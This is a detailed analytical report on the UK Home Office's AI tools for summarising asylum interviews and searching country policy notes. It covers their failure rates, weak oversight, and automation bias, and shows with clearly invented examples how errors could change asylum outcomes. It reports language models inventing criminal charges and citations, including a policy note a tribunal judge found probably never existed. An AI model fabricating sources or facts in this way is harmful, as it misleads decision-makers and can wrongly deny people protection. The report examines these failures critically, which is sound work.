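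Models newer than GPT-4o may well make fewer mistakes, but no comparison on asylum interviews appears to have been published. The nearest evidence is another informal test by Illingworth, who put health questions to four chatbots in October 2026 and "found the errors gone and the omissions still there". The result fits the difference between errors and omissions, although health questions differ from interview transcripts. A better model may stop inventing a criminal charge but still omit details a caseworker will need, because it has to predict which of a claimant's many statements will matter.

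The Home Office may have to change models in any case. The Open Rights Group notes that Microsoft regularly updates and replaces the model versions in its service, which can alter a tool's output even if the department changes nothing. OpenAI told *WIRED* that it would retire GPT-4 in January, according to Bot Mutiny. If that includes the version ACS uses, the 2026 failure rates will soon be for a model caseworkers no longer use.

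## Errors in the country policy search tool

Home Office specialists have counted failures among the interview summaries, but no comparable figure has appeared for APS, the country policy tool, from either its pilot or live use.

### From question to answer

The Home Office evaluation does not explain how APS searches the country policy notes and information responses. Tools like this usually split their documents into short passages and search for those closest in meaning to the question. They then give these passages to a language model and instruct it to answer from them. APS probably works similarly.

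The caseworker begins by typing a question, and its wording can skew the answer. In the invented interview, the claimant's uncle has threatened to kill her and has a friend in the police. A caseworker might ask, "Which cities could she safely move to?", which presumes that some city is safe. Language models tend to answer as if a question's premise were true, so the tool may list cities even if the note casts doubt on whether a woman without family support could live alone in any of them. A question can also be too narrow. A search about trade unionists will probably find nothing on women threatened by relatives, and before the interview the caseworker may not know that the claim involves both.

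The search can find the wrong passage, which the model may then summarise perfectly. The Home Office often has several notes on one country, and a paragraph can closely resemble the question but concern different people, such as opposition politicians instead of union members. The search may also find the right note but miss the relevant paragraph, for example because the paragraph refers to "honour" crimes and the caseworker asked about an uncle.

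The right passage may also be out of date. In its January policy paper, the Open Rights Group argued that country guidance is slow to change and that this delay carries over to APS. Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria fell in December 2024, during the last weeks of the APS pilot, which made any note on how it treated its opponents outdated. Caseworkers were unlikely to miss that, but they could easily miss a new law or a change in how the police behave in one region. A newly written answer can make old information look current unless the answer includes the date of the note.

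Next, the model writes its answer. Suppose the search has found this passage, which is also invented:

> Women who fear violence from relatives can generally obtain protection in the capital. Police elsewhere often turn them away, and protection is unlikely to be effective where the relative has connections to the police.

APS might cite the note correctly and answer that women who fear violence from relatives can obtain police protection. This answer would leave out three qualifications, including the one about connections, which applies to this claimant. The Open Rights Group warns that APS can also misquote its sources and invent citations. Language models have done both elsewhere, but the group gives no example of APS doing so.

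Finally, the caseworker has to open the source. The Home Office evaluation states that caseworkers cannot decide a claim from APS alone and "need to access the full CPIN or COIR" (a COIR is a response to a country information request). In this example, reading the passage would correct the mistake in under a minute. It would not help if the search had missed a relevant passage, because the references lead only to passages the tool found.

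The duty to consult the note may also be weaker than it sounds because, according to Alsherif and Deen, caseworkers do not have to check the tools' output against the original material. This is consistent with the evaluation if caseworkers must consult the note but need not compare the answer with it. Written instructions could settle the point, but Norris told Parliament in spring 2026 that APS had no standard operating procedure, although caseworkers had received "comprehensive training" before it went live.

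### Summaries of summaries

The Open Rights Group calls APS answers "summaries of summaries" because the notes that APS summarises have already lost detail from their own sources. The invented note, for example, might be based on a charity's report on 40 women who asked the police for protection from relatives. Police helped nine of the 12 women in the capital and none of the 28 elsewhere. The note reduces this to "generally" in the capital and "often turn them away" elsewhere, and APS reduces the note to a statement that women can obtain protection. A report in which police refused 31 of 40 women thus ends up supporting the view that the police protect them.

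A caseworker who opens the note will find the qualifications that the tool left out, but would have to read the charity's report to learn that police refused every woman outside the capital.

The group also argues that APS amplifies any bias in the notes because it draws almost entirely on Home Office documents, and that this disadvantages people whose circumstances are unusual. Part of this criticism applies to the notes themselves, which caseworkers used long before APS existed. Restricting the tool to a known set of documents also keeps out unreliable material from the internet. But a full note shows which sources it relies on and where they disagree, and a short answer from APS may leave that out.

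Three quarters of the pilot users surveyed thought the Home Office could usefully develop APS further, for example by adding sources. According to the evaluation, the tool's limits were deliberate, to stop caseworkers relying on it too much.

### What the pilot measured

The Home Office tested APS between October and December 2024 in two decision-making units, neither of which had taken part in the ACS pilot. Fifty caseworkers used the tool and logged 270 cases, while a comparison group of 30 logged 214. On average, the test group spent 37 minutes less per case researching country policy.

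Users considered 82% of queries sufficiently answered. The other main results come from a survey after the pilot. Of the 39 people who responded, 31 (79%) were confident that APS's answers accurately represented the country policy note, and two (5%) were not. The other six or so presumably had no firm view. The Open Rights Group cites the 5% as evidence of doubts about APS, but two people are too few to show much either way.

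None of these figures is an accuracy rate. In the ACS pilot, specialists read every summary and rejected the faulty ones, but the evaluation does not report that anyone compared APS's answers with the notes and counted the mistakes.

Users' confidence would be good evidence if they had made that comparison themselves, but the survey results do not show how many did. People usually ask a question because they do not know the answer, though they can still tell when a reply is missing or irrelevant. Such replies may account for many of the 18% of queries that fell short. The invented answer about police protection would have seemed sufficient, and it had a reference.

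54% of respondents said they would continue to use the tool, far fewer than were confident in it. Some saw no benefit over searching the notes directly, so they may have objected to the tool because they did not find it useful.

The Open Rights Group's January paper also reports that a caseworker in the APS pilot complained of missing source references. This may be a mix-up between the tools, because the published evaluation attributes that complaint to users of ACS.

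As an indirect check, assessors in the pilot used Calibre to review a sample of decisions from both groups and found a similar proportion sound in each. The evaluation does not give the sample size, and even a large sample could have missed a real effect. According to Tuckett's inspection report, about 6% of asylum decisions get the lowest score in routine checks, mainly because the outcome is probably wrong. Even if the assessors had reviewed all 484 logged cases, a rise from 6% to 9% among APS users would have been too small to distinguish from chance.

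### What the borders inspector found

Tuckett's inspection covered the first months of APS in general use and found that the tool's "effectiveness and reliability were varied". That phrase is the only judgement that an official body outside the Home Office has published on APS in live use. The report does not explain whether the tool's performance varied between units, between users or between kinds of question.

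An annex gives the results of a survey that closed in early August 2025, just after the rollout. Of 252 caseworkers, 95 (38%) had used APS. Managers blamed a lack of awareness on the simultaneous arrival of Copilot, Microsoft's general AI assistant.

The survey also asked whether the AI tools that caseworkers had used were accurate and relevant. Of the 138 who gave an opinion, 72 (52%) agreed and 21 (15%) disagreed. This looks much less favourable than the pilot's results, but the question covered all AI tools, including the tools other than APS and ACS that 38 respondents had used. Only 110 people had reported using any AI tool, so at least 28 of those who gave an opinion had apparently never used one, which makes the answers partly unreliable.

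According to Bot Mutiny, the inspectorate pointed to the same finding when *WIRED* asked it about the tools in October 2026. The inspectorate has published nothing more specific about APS since.

### What ministers have said about testing

On 17 April 2026, Norris told Parliament that specialists were still testing APS after its rollout. They worked with the Country Policy and Information Team, the Home Office unit that writes the country policy notes and is therefore well placed to spot bad summaries of them. Norris repeated this in two further answers on 28 April, describing the testing in one of them as part of the "ongoing evaluation" of APS.

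In June, Alsherif and Deen described a feedback inbox as the only oversight mechanism, disregarding the testing Norris had reported. According to the Electronic Immigration Network, Norris's successor, Turley, confirmed in August that testing of APS had stopped.

The ministers' statements can both be true if the testing stopped between the end of April and August. In that case, it continued for at least nine months after the rollout, and the Home Office may have results that it has not released. It is not clear whether the specialists marked answers that caseworkers had received or answers to their own test questions, which would be weaker evidence of errors in live use. If the testing had produced an error rate for APS by April, Norris had an obvious opportunity to publish it in that month's answer on error rates, which included none for the tool.

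The Open Rights Group concludes that there is "no quality check control for the generated text from the APS tool". That fits the period since testing ended, but may be too broad for the months before. The pilot evaluation called for continuous monitoring, but more than a year after every caseworker gained access to APS, no error rate for its live use is public.

After the group published its report, a Home Office spokesperson told *WIRED* that the department regularly monitors both tools' performance. The testing has ended, and the remaining checks that ministers have described for APS are a log of queries, the feedback inbox and the ordinary quality checks on interviews and decisions.

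The log could be the most useful of these. According to Norris, the Home Office records every question put to the tool, and the records are "auditable". Ministers have not reported that anyone has audited them. Norris mentioned only the questions, but if the log also includes the answers, specialists could draw 200 at random and compare each with the notes. Finding 20 faulty answers would put the underlying error rate between about 7 and 15%, a better estimate than any now public. If the log contains only questions, specialists would have to run them again, and the tool might give different answers, particularly if the notes or the model had changed.

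The inbox depends on caseworkers noticing mistakes and taking the time to report them. The Home Office has not said how many reports it has received about APS. For ACS, Illingworth found that the inbox received seven reports in four months, far fewer than the 45 summaries that specialists marked as failed. The inbox can help to fix reported faults, but a lack of reports about APS would be poor evidence that its answers are accurate.

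### A country policy note that probably never existed

Caseworkers can also get country information from AI tools that the Home Office has not approved for this purpose. The department does not allow Copilot in asylum interviews or decisions, but Tuckett's inspectors found evidence that staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in interviews and decision letters. Managers said they had dealt with these cases.

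In a July 2026 court case, a judge found that a country policy note the Home Office had relied on to refuse asylum had probably never existed, according to *Une Marocaine demande l'asile, Londres lui oppose un rapport fantôme* (Betty de G., 2026), an article on the news site Bladi.net. The applicant was a Moroccan woman who said she had fled with her child from a forced marriage. The Law Platform's *UK Judge Questions Home Office's Alleged AI Use* reports that the refusal letter cited the note, dated July 2021, which supposedly showed that Morocco offered enough protection to women in her position.

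APS may not have produced this citation. Inventing citations is a typical language model error, but a general chatbot could have made it, or a person could have misdated or misnamed a real document. If the caseworker wrote the refusal after APS became available, the query log might help narrow down the source, because it should show whether anyone asked the tool about protection for women in Morocco.

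## Whether caseworkers catch the errors

If the country policy note in the Moroccan woman's case never existed, nobody at the Home Office can have opened it before the refusal letter went out. The department relies on caseworkers to make such checks for both tools. Its specialists read only a small sample of ACS summaries, so in most claims the caseworker is the only official likely to notice a mistake before the decision.

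### The duty to read everything

In April 2026 an MP asked what the Home Office was doing to keep incomplete or inaccurate ACS summaries from reaching caseworkers. Norris replied that caseworkers must read all the evidence and notes on a claimant's case before they decide it. He also mentioned the routine quality checks and a feedback inbox, but no filter that would stop a faulty summary before it reached a caseworker.

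Ministers add that nobody can use the tools to decide a claim, and a Home Office spokesperson told *WIRED* that they "cannot be used in isolation", as Bot Mutiny reported. Neither tool grants or refuses asylum, but a caseworker can still rely on the summary when writing a decision, having read only part of the transcript. The Open Rights Group argued in its January policy paper that the tools "directly shape the information base" for decisions. Norris came close to agreeing when he told Parliament that AI would give caseworkers "insightful information that further informs outcomes".

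The duty to read the evidence also doesn't require caseworkers to check the summary against it. A caseworker could read all 50 pages of a transcript and never go back to the summary that gave them their first impression of the claim. Alsherif and Deen conclude that, without a requirement to compare the two, the quality of oversight depends on each caseworker.

### What the 23 minutes could mean

In the pilot, caseworkers with an ACS summary spent on average 23 minutes (32%) less reviewing the transcript than the comparison group. Norris repeated both figures to Parliament in March 2026. They imply that a review took about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 minutes with one.

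The summary may simply have made a full reading faster. Someone who already knows that a claim concerns a teachers' union and a threatening uncle can follow a disordered account more easily, and needs to turn back less often to work out who "they" are. Pilot users told the Home Office evaluators that the summary refreshed their memory and showed them the basis of the claim. The timings are consistent with this explanation. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, a 40-page transcript of 250 words a page takes about 42 minutes. Caseworkers with a summary could have read the transcript once, while those without one could have also reread much of it.

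Illingworth prefers the other explanation. He argues that the 23 minutes saved would have been spent reading the transcript, so the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces the record. This goes too far, because caseworkers may have spent some of that time rereading or looking for a name. But rereading is also how a caseworker notices that two detentions were separate events, so cutting even that time could make errors harder to catch.

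Some pilot users reported that ACS saved them little time because it gave no references to the transcript. They were presumably trying to check its output. If so, the average time saving came largely from caseworkers who checked less.

The measurement is fairly weak because caseworkers logged their own times and the comparison group logged only 95 cases. According to Norris, the Cabinet Office Evaluation Taskforce, which advises departments on evaluation, reviewed and agreed the methods. That does not help to choose between the two explanations, since the published result does not show how much of each transcript caseworkers read. A record of which pages they opened, and for how long, would be more useful.

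The 23-minute saving also excludes the time specialists spent screening the pilot summaries. Without that screening, a careful caseworker ought to spend longer on the comparison and may save less time.

The evaluators looked for over-reliance only by asking about it. None of the people they interviewed (there were 11 interviews after the second phase) felt that the summary had influenced their decisions or could do so, because they said it did not replace any stage of the process. But a summary can influence a decision without replacing a stage, and people are not always aware of what has influenced them. Assessors also reviewed a sample of pilot decisions, and none of their reasons for finding a decision unsound concerned the tool. This is mildly reassuring about screened summaries, but a test of whether caseworkers catch errors would have to leave some errors in the summaries.

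### Tracing a sentence back to the transcript

The missing references make false statements harder to check than true ones. In the invented summary, police charged the claimant with unlawful assembly. With a reference, the caseworker could turn to the cited lines, find an arrest without a charge, and correct the summary within a minute. Without one, the caseworker has to read the whole transcript to establish that it mentions no charge. Searching for "charge" is quicker but unreliable, because the interpreter may have said "accused" or "took me to court". If the statement were true, the caseworker could stop reading on finding the passage that supports it.

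A caseworker who suspected an error could trace it, but only by doing the reading that the summary is supposed to shorten, so Illingworth is wrong to write that they could not. His evidence also comes from the pilot, and the live version may differ.

If the refusal letter repeats the invented charge, an assessor who compares the letter with the transcript after the decision will take it for the caseworker's mistake. The assessor would also have to open the summary to discover that the charge came from ACS.

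### Experiments with wrong advice

Psychologists call the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion over other evidence "automation bias". Nobody has published an experiment on it with asylum caseworkers, but researchers have deliberately given wrong advice to people in other professions and counted how often they followed it.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced group rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group fell from 82% to 46%. Wrong suggestions misled the radiologists even though they had the original evidence, the scan, in front of them. An ACS summary may be less persuasive than a suggested rating, however, because it contains no recommendation to grant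 or refuse asylum.

In a second experiment, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025), 44 doctors in Pakistan were given six written cases with advice from GPT-4o, the same model as the Home Office's. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, and the others scored 85%. All 44 had taken a course on using AI and were free to ignore the advice. The drop is much smaller than the radiologists', partly because the advice on the other three cases was sound, and perhaps also because the doctors had to reason through each case in writing.

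In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants the task most like reading an asylum file. The consultants had to advise a company using a spreadsheet and notes of interviews with its staff. The spreadsheet seemed to give a clear answer, but details in the interviews pointed to a different one, which GPT-4 tended to miss. About 84% of the consultants who worked without AI got the right answer, compared with 70% of those who had only the AI and 60% of those who had also received a short introduction to using it.

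These results make it unlikely that caseworkers catch every error. They don't show what share of ACS's errors caseworkers catch, because the participants had no legal duty to read everything, and a caseworker who conducted the interview remembers some of it. That memory may be the best protection available. In the borders inspector's 2025 survey, published in Tuckett's report, 73% of caseworkers said they always or often used the "interview-decide" model, in which the interviewer also decides the claim.

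### What the later quality checks pick up

When a caseworker misses an error, the next chance to find it is the routine quality check recorded in Calibre. The Home Office aims to check 2% of decisions, down from an earlier target of 3.5%, and now checks 2% of interviews as well.

The assessors sort mistakes into three grades. A minor error does not detract from the reasoning and would not affect the outcome. A significant error does detract from it, through "serious weaknesses or omissions". A fail error, which the framework also calls critical, means that nobody can necessarily rely on the outcome. The scores follow from these grades, and Tuckett's inspectors counted them for the 12 months to October 2025:

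| Score | What the assessor found | Sampled decisions |
|---|---|---|
| QS1 | Less than 20% minor errors | 1,174 (39%) |
| QS2 | 20% or more minor errors | 456 (15%) |
| QS3 | At least one significant error | 687 (23%) |
| QS4 | At least one fail error, but the outcome is probably correct | 537 (18%) |
| QS5 | At least one fail error, and the outcome is probably wrong or the error concerns a special policy such as safeguarding | 186 (6%) |

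The Home Office regards QS1 and QS2 as satisfactory, and 54% of the sampled decisions met that standard. Its own analysis gave 62% for the same period, and the inspectors could not reconcile the two figures.

The Home Office's published statistics count everything from QS1 to QS4 as correct, according to *A quick one from me on the stats*, a post in an immigration newsletter, even though caseworkers have to go back and correct decisions scored QS3 or QS4. The post considers the 6% in QS5 unrealistically low, because judges allowed 39% of the asylum appeals they decided between July and September 2025. The comparison is loose, because Calibre covers both grants and refusals, while appeals concern only refusals, claimants choose which ones to contest, and the judge may hear new evidence. An internal review gives better grounds for doubting the 6%. In August and September 2025, senior Home Office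 staff reviewed 47 decisions to grant asylum and found that 37 did not contain enough evidence to support a decision. The inspectors called the exercise limited, but the routine checks that found 6% of outcomes probably wrong may well be missing some.

An error that began in ACS could receive any of these scores. If a refusal left out the June detention described in the invented interview, an assessor who read the transcript would probably record a significant error or a fail error, while one who read only the refusal letter might record nothing. Assessors can only infer from the decision what the caseworker read. The Open Rights Group found that the check does not cover the AI summary.

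Senior caseworkers are supposed to review the technical specialists' checks every two months, but Tuckett's inspectors found that several units were not doing so. Where reviews did take place, only 38% of those covering decisions were satisfactory.

Caseworkers also hear little about mistakes found later. Since the Home Office moved to a new casework system, it has been unable to give decision-making units data on the results of appeals against their decisions. It expected to fix this by the end of 2025. Without that data, a caseworker who had relied on a faulty summary might never learn that it was wrong.

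### The inbox and the training

Caseworkers who notice a faulty summary can report it to a dedicated inbox, but Illingworth found that it received only seven reports about ACS in four months. Even on the lowest of the rough estimates above, ACS produced 4,060 summaries in that time. If 15% of them were faulty, there would be about 600 faulty summaries, with one report for every 87.

Caseworkers may have noticed more errors than the seven they reported, but the Home Office does not learn about the ones that go unreported. Many caseworkers may have spotted a wrong date, ignored the summary and carried on with the transcript, since reporting the error does nothing for the claim in front of them.

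Norris told Parliament that all Home Office staff had to complete a learning package called "AI for all" in 2025, in addition to the training that caseworkers received on APS. Alsherif and Deen call the training inadequate and object that the minister did not say what it covered, how long it lasted or whether anyone assessed it. The Electronic Immigration Network reports that ORG found contradictions between answers to parliamentary questions and replies to freedom of information requests.

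The results of the inspector's survey, which closed just after the APS rollout, seem to conflict with the minister's account. When asked whether the AI tools they had used were accurate, 114 of the 252 caseworkers (45%) chose "not applicable", defined on the form as not having completed the training. If they all meant that literally, many caseworkers had access to APS before they had learned to use it. But 142 respondents had never used an AI tool, and "not applicable" was the only option they could choose to say so.

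Norris described training on AI in general and APS in particular. It is less clear what caseworkers learned about ACS before they began to use it. The day after ACS went live, Norris still said in one answer that it had not gone live.

A course on ACS could usefully teach caseworkers to look for omissions, since nothing in a fluent summary shows what was left out. Telling them that AI makes mistakes is probably not enough, because the Pakistani doctors had completed a whole course and still followed some of the bad advice.

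### Working conditions

Checking a summary properly takes time, and the borders inspector's report of June 2026 describes a workforce with little to spare. In the survey, 84% of caseworkers said that senior managers prioritised the quantity of their work, 2% said quality, and 11% said both. Managers told the inspectors that the two mattered equally. However, they had raised productivity targets in July 2025, when none of the main units was meeting its quality target, and made no equivalent change for quality. In the same survey, 86% of caseworkers disagreed that the targets were at the right level.

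A caseworker under this pressure has a reason to trust the summary. If ACS saves 23 minutes and managers come to expect the extra output, anyone who spends those minutes checking will fall behind. This is only a risk, because Tuckett's report does not link the higher targets to AI and the inspection ended before ACS went live.

High turnover also weakens this check. Between April 2024 and May 2025, 882 caseworkers left, an annual rate of 42%, typically after about 11 months in the job. When an interviewer leaves before deciding a claim, the case passes to someone who wasn't at the interview. That person needs the summary more than the interviewer would, and is less likely to notice if it leaves something out.

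The mammography experiment suggests that experience also matters, although even the experienced radiologists followed many of the wrong suggestions. The Home Office hired more than 800 caseworkers in 2023 without testing them for the skills the job requires, such as analysing evidence. Only 26% of those surveyed felt that their training had equipped them to write refusals effectively, and 44% had received no mentoring.

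The survey may exaggerate the discontent, because unhappy staff have more reason to reply. Conditions may also have improved since. The number of claims awaiting a decision fell below the department's target of 50,000 in November 2025, which could ease the pressure. The Home Office has also accepted all three of the inspector's recommendations, including one to restore quality to the same standing as productivity, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Five reports by independent immigration inspector published*.

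### Whether decisions have become faster

If the tools save about an hour on each claim, as the two pilots together suggest, caseworkers could in principle decide more claims or spend longer checking each one. But ORG's analysis of Home Office data shows no increase in decisions. Since April 2026, the average number of decisions a month has been about 42% lower than a year earlier, and the mean wait between interview and decision has been 29% longer, the Electronic Immigration Network reports.

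Neither change can be blamed on the tools without knowing what else changed. The number of claims waiting fell from 97,787 at the end of 2023 to about 58,500 in October 2025, and to under 50,000 a month later, so caseworkers may have had less to decide. High staff turnover would also reduce output.

The average wait can rise even if no claim takes longer than a similar claim did a year earlier. For example, if a unit decides 90 simple claims that have each waited 60 days since the interview and ten difficult ones that have each waited 300, the mean wait is 84 days. If the next year it decides 80 simple claims and 20 difficult ones, with the same waits for each kind, the mean rises by 29% to 108 days. This could happen in a department that had already cleared most of its simple claims.

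The dates also make it hard to attribute a difference between the two years to ACS, which went live at the end of April 2026. A claimant who received a decision that May after waiting six months had spent about five of them waiting before the tool was in use. APS is a better candidate because it reached all caseworkers in July 2025, but other changes in the asylum system over the same period could also explain a difference.

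The figures cannot show that the tools save no time, since output might have fallen further without them. But they undermine any suggestion that the time saved in the pilot has led to a visible increase in decisions. To measure the effect of ACS, the Home Office would have needed to introduce it in some units first and compare them with the rest, but it gave the tool to every caseworker at once. It could still compare similar claims decided with and without a summary, if it allowed for the possibility that caseworkers choose to use ACS on the longest interviews.

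## How an error could change the outcome of a claim

An error that a caseworker misses can change the outcome of a claim when it affects one of the points that decide whether someone is a refugee, some of which are harder to prove than others. Some other errors make no difference. If an ACS summary says the invented claimant left her country in July 2024 instead of August, for example, she will probably get the same decision.

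### What the caseworker has to decide

According to the Open Rights Group's legal opinion, which describes the law as of March 2026, section 32 of the Nationality and Borders Act 2022 sets a different standard of proof for each stage of the two-part test. At the first stage, the claimant must prove a relevant characteristic and a fear of persecution on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not). At the second stage, which concerns what would happen on return, it need only be reasonably likely that the claimant would be persecuted and lack protection. The courts have not set a percentage for "reasonably likely", but it is well below 50%.

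Applied to the claimant in the invented interview, the test looks like this:

| Question | Standard of proof | Evidence in the interview |
|---|---|---|
| Does she have a characteristic that refugee law covers? | More likely than not | Her union work, which the police may treat as political opposition (lines 2 and 3) |
| Does she fear persecution because of it? | More likely than not | Two detentions, a beating and her uncle's threat (lines 2, 5, 8 and 9) |
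| Would she face persecution on return? | Reasonably likely | The same events, and the men who have asked for her since (line 10) |
| Would she lack protection from the state? | Reasonably likely | The police beat her, and her uncle has a friend in the police (lines 7 and 9) |
| Is there a safe part of the country where she could live? | No, if persecution is reasonably likely there too; otherwise the caseworker judges whether she could reasonably be expected to move | Little in these ten lines, so the country policy note matters most |

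Every row of the table depends on whether the caseworker believes the claimant. Few claimants can document a beating in a police cell, so the interview is often the main evidence. The Immigration Rules allow a caseworker to accept a statement without documents if, among other conditions, it is coherent and plausible and does not conflict with what is known about the country. A claimant can therefore lose the benefit of this rule if a summary introduces a contradiction or APS misreports the policy note.

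The higher standard at the first stage makes some errors more dangerous than before. For claims made before 28 June 2022, the lower standard applied throughout. In a case from 2000 that the legal opinion quotes, Lord Justice Sedley wrote that "everything capable of having a bearing has to be given the weight" it deserves, with no cut-off based on probability. The first stage now has a cut-off. Suppose a caseworker who read the whole transcript would be 60% sure that the claimant fears persecution over her union work, while one who relied on a faulty summary would be 45% sure. Both would have met the old standard, but 45% falls short of the new one. Caseworkers do not score claims in percentages, but a modest loss of evidence can have the same effect on a borderline claim.

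A claimant who fails at the first stage may still be protected from removal. Under Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the UK must not send anyone to a country where there are substantial grounds for believing that they face a real risk of torture or inhuman treatment. The reason for the harm does not matter, and the higher standard in section 32 does not apply. But a caseworker who missed that police beat the claimant's feet will probably underestimate this risk too.

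### How an error could lead to a refusal

The invented summary left out the June detention, when police held the claimant for eleven days and beat her. Under the Immigration Rules, past persecution is a serious indication that a person's fear is well founded, unless there is good reason to think it will not happen again. Without the June detention, her only recorded history with the police is two nights in custody, which a caseworker might not regard as persecution. Her uncle's threat then appears to be the main danger, and the claim starts to look like a family dispute.

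That change also affects the questions about protection and relocation. A claimant persecuted by the police cannot usually be expected to ask them for help or to escape them by moving to another city, but one who fears a relative has to show why the authorities would not protect her and why she could not move out of his reach. The Home Office might therefore refuse her claim on the grounds that she has not suffered persecution, that the police could protect her from her uncle and that she could live safely in the capital. All three reasons could result from the same omission, although they would look separate.

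A distortion is more likely to damage her credibility. A different faulty summary might merge the two detentions: "In March 2024 police detained her for eleven days and beat her feet." This includes all the violence, but if she told the official at registration that it happened in June, and a doctor's letter also dates her injuries to June, the caseworker has two dates for the worst event in her account and may conclude that she made it up. Checking the transcript would resolve the contradiction, because it agrees with the registration record and the letter. But a caseworker who trusts the summary has no reason to suspect that the software caused the contradiction.

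A caseworker who thinks the claimant lied about the detention may also reject her statement that men have come to the house to ask for her, because only her word supports it. The refusal letter would then describe her account as inconsistent, and that wording would give no sign of an error by ACS.

The vaguest line in the invented summary, that her family "has had difficulties since", leaves out the only evidence that anyone is still looking for her. Because the second stage is about the future, a caseworker could believe everything she said about 2024 and still refuse the claim on the grounds that the danger has passed.

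An APS error can lead to a refusal even if the caseworker believes the whole account. If APS leaves out the invented policy note's exception for relatives with police connections, return will seem safe. A caseworker who remembers the claimant's uncle and his friend in the police might notice the omission. But mistakes by the two tools can make each other harder to spot. If ACS has also left out the friend, the caseworker has no reason to look for such an exception.

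Real notes contain similar qualifications. The Home Office's *Country policy and information note* (2026) on fear of the Taliban in Afghanistan describes the Taliban as a hierarchical body that follows its leaders' instructions. It adds that some powerful leaders and local actors are "able to act independently". If an APS answer left out the second point, a caseworker could give too little weight to a threat from a local commander who was ignoring official policy. There is no evidence that APS has given such an answer.

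Errors like these can make a decision unlawful as well as wrong. According to the legal opinion, a public body errs in law if it bases a decision on a material error of fact that causes unfairness. Relying on the invented criminal charge might meet that test. The body must also take account of all relevant considerations and make reasonable enquiries. A caseworker who read only the summary, and so never learned of the June detention, would probably have failed in that duty.

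### How an error could lead to a grant

The same kinds of mistake can help a claimant. The invented summary wrongly described the uncle as a police officer, so police protection from him would seem much less likely. It also stated that police had charged her with unlawful assembly, which a caseworker might take as a sign that she would face arrest at the airport.

A summary can also leave out a good reason to doubt a claim. If a claimant gives two incompatible accounts of an arrest, the model may include only one, and the caseworker would then never ask about the discrepancy. An omission could matter even more if it concerned the claimant's own conduct. The Refugee Convention excludes people when there are serious reasons to consider that they have committed war crimes or certain other grave offences, and a summary could omit a claimant's only mention of serving in an abusive militia. A summary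 of a policy note might leave out that only prominent union organisers are at risk, which would make an ordinary member appear to be in more danger than she is.

It is hard to predict whether a particular error will help or harm a claim. The invented charge might help the claimant at first, but a caseworker who expected court papers and found none could start to doubt her. Another caseworker might see a charge of unlawful assembly as ordinary law enforcement.

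Omissions probably harm claimants more often than they help them. Claimants have to prove their case, and most of what they say in the interview is meant to support it, so a fact omitted at random is more likely to be one that would have helped. False statements and distortions don't obviously harm claimants more often than they help. The failure counts don't show whether this is true, because the Home Office has not published which mistakes the specialists found or whether those mistakes favoured claimants.

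Wrongful grants are also less likely to be discovered, because a person who has received asylum has no reason to appeal. The Home Office will probably find the mistake only if it happens to check the decision.

### What the pilots found about decisions

The Home Office evaluation of the two pilots provides the strongest evidence that errors do not change outcomes. Assessors judged a similar share of sampled decisions to be sound with and without each tool, and did not attribute any of the flawed decisions to ACS.

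In the ACS pilot, the evaluators found no significant difference in claim outcomes between the test and comparison groups for the most common nationality. In the APS pilot, outcomes were similar across nationalities and reasons for claiming asylum.

If the tools had often seriously misled caseworkers, the results would probably have shown some sign of it. But the results are also consistent with a mixture of harm and benefit. A summary might mislead one caseworker and help another notice a fact they would otherwise have missed, leaving the average quality unchanged. That would be reasonable for the department, but it would not help the claimant whose caseworker was misled.

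More fundamentally, the ACS pilot cannot show how the summaries that specialists judged faulty would have affected decisions, because the specialists had already removed them.

The pilot was also too small to detect anything but a large effect. Suppose the assessors reviewed all 334 logged cases in the test groups and all 95 in the comparison groups, and that 6% of outcomes were probably wrong without ACS, as in the Home Office's routine checks. ACS would have had to raise that share to about 15% for the pilot to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the assessors reviewed fewer cases, the increase would have had to be larger.

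Similarly, the fact that no flawed decision was attributed to ACS is limited evidence that ACS causes none. If assessors had reviewed all 334 decisions and correctly found that ACS had spoiled none of them, the true rate at which it spoils decisions could still be almost 1%. If they had reviewed only 30, it could be about 10%. Both figures assume that assessors would recognise an error from ACS, which would require comparing the decision with both the summary and the transcript. The evaluation does not mention such a comparison.

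Comparing the outcomes of claims has a different weakness, since wrongful refusals and wrongful grants can cancel out. If ACS turned five grants into refusals and five refusals into grants, the grant rate would not change, though ten people would have received the wrong decision. The evaluators acknowledge that the ACS pilot was too small to fully test for differences between groups of claimants, so a fault that mainly affected speakers of one language could have gone unnoticed.

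Even a harmful effect on many people could be hard to detect statistically. Suppose 15% of summaries are faulty, which is the lower of the two failure rates from live use. Suppose also that caseworkers miss one faulty summary in five, and that one in ten of those they miss changes the outcome; both of these figures are guesses. ACS would then cause a wrong decision in 30 of every 10,000 claims, but the overall share of wrong outcomes would rise only from 6% to 6.3%. Detecting that rise reliably would take roughly 100,000 decisions made with the tool and another 100,000 made without it.

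The Home Office could learn more from a much smaller check of the 45 live summaries that its specialists failed at first review. It should be able to identify the claims they came from. For each claim that now has a decision, an assessor could check whether the decision letter repeats the summary's mistake or overlooks the fact it left out. This would show whether known errors were reaching decisions, though it would not give an exact rate of wrong outcomes. The Home Office has not published any such check.

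### Whether either tool has caused a wrong decision

Nobody has publicly traced a wrong decision to ACS or APS. In its October report, the Open Rights Group warns of "catastrophic consequences" for claimants but does not identify a decision that either tool changed.

That is weak evidence that no such decision exists. A refusal letter normally gives the caseworker's reasons without showing whether a fact came from the transcript or from a summary. The routine quality checks do not cover the summary, and the claimant does not receive it. ACS had also been in live use for less than six months when the group reported, so many of the claims it summarised may not have been decided by then.

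The July 2026 case of the Moroccan woman and her child is the closest thing to a public example, but nothing links it to either tool. The Law Platform, a legal news site, describes the case in detail, based on a report in *The Guardian*. The woman said she had endured forced child marriage, rape and years of violence. She described her husband as a powerful convicted criminal and said he might kill her if she returned. The Home Office refused her claim, citing a July 2021 country policy note as evidence that she would have enough protection.

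The case reached the Upper Tribunal, where the judge could not find the note. It was not in public records, and the Home Office's own country policy team could not confirm that it existed. The judge compared relying on it to relying on "bogus evidence". The judge wrote that the references to it "bear hallmarks consistent with the use of artificial intelligence", and that it would be "an extremely serious failing" if AI had invented them.

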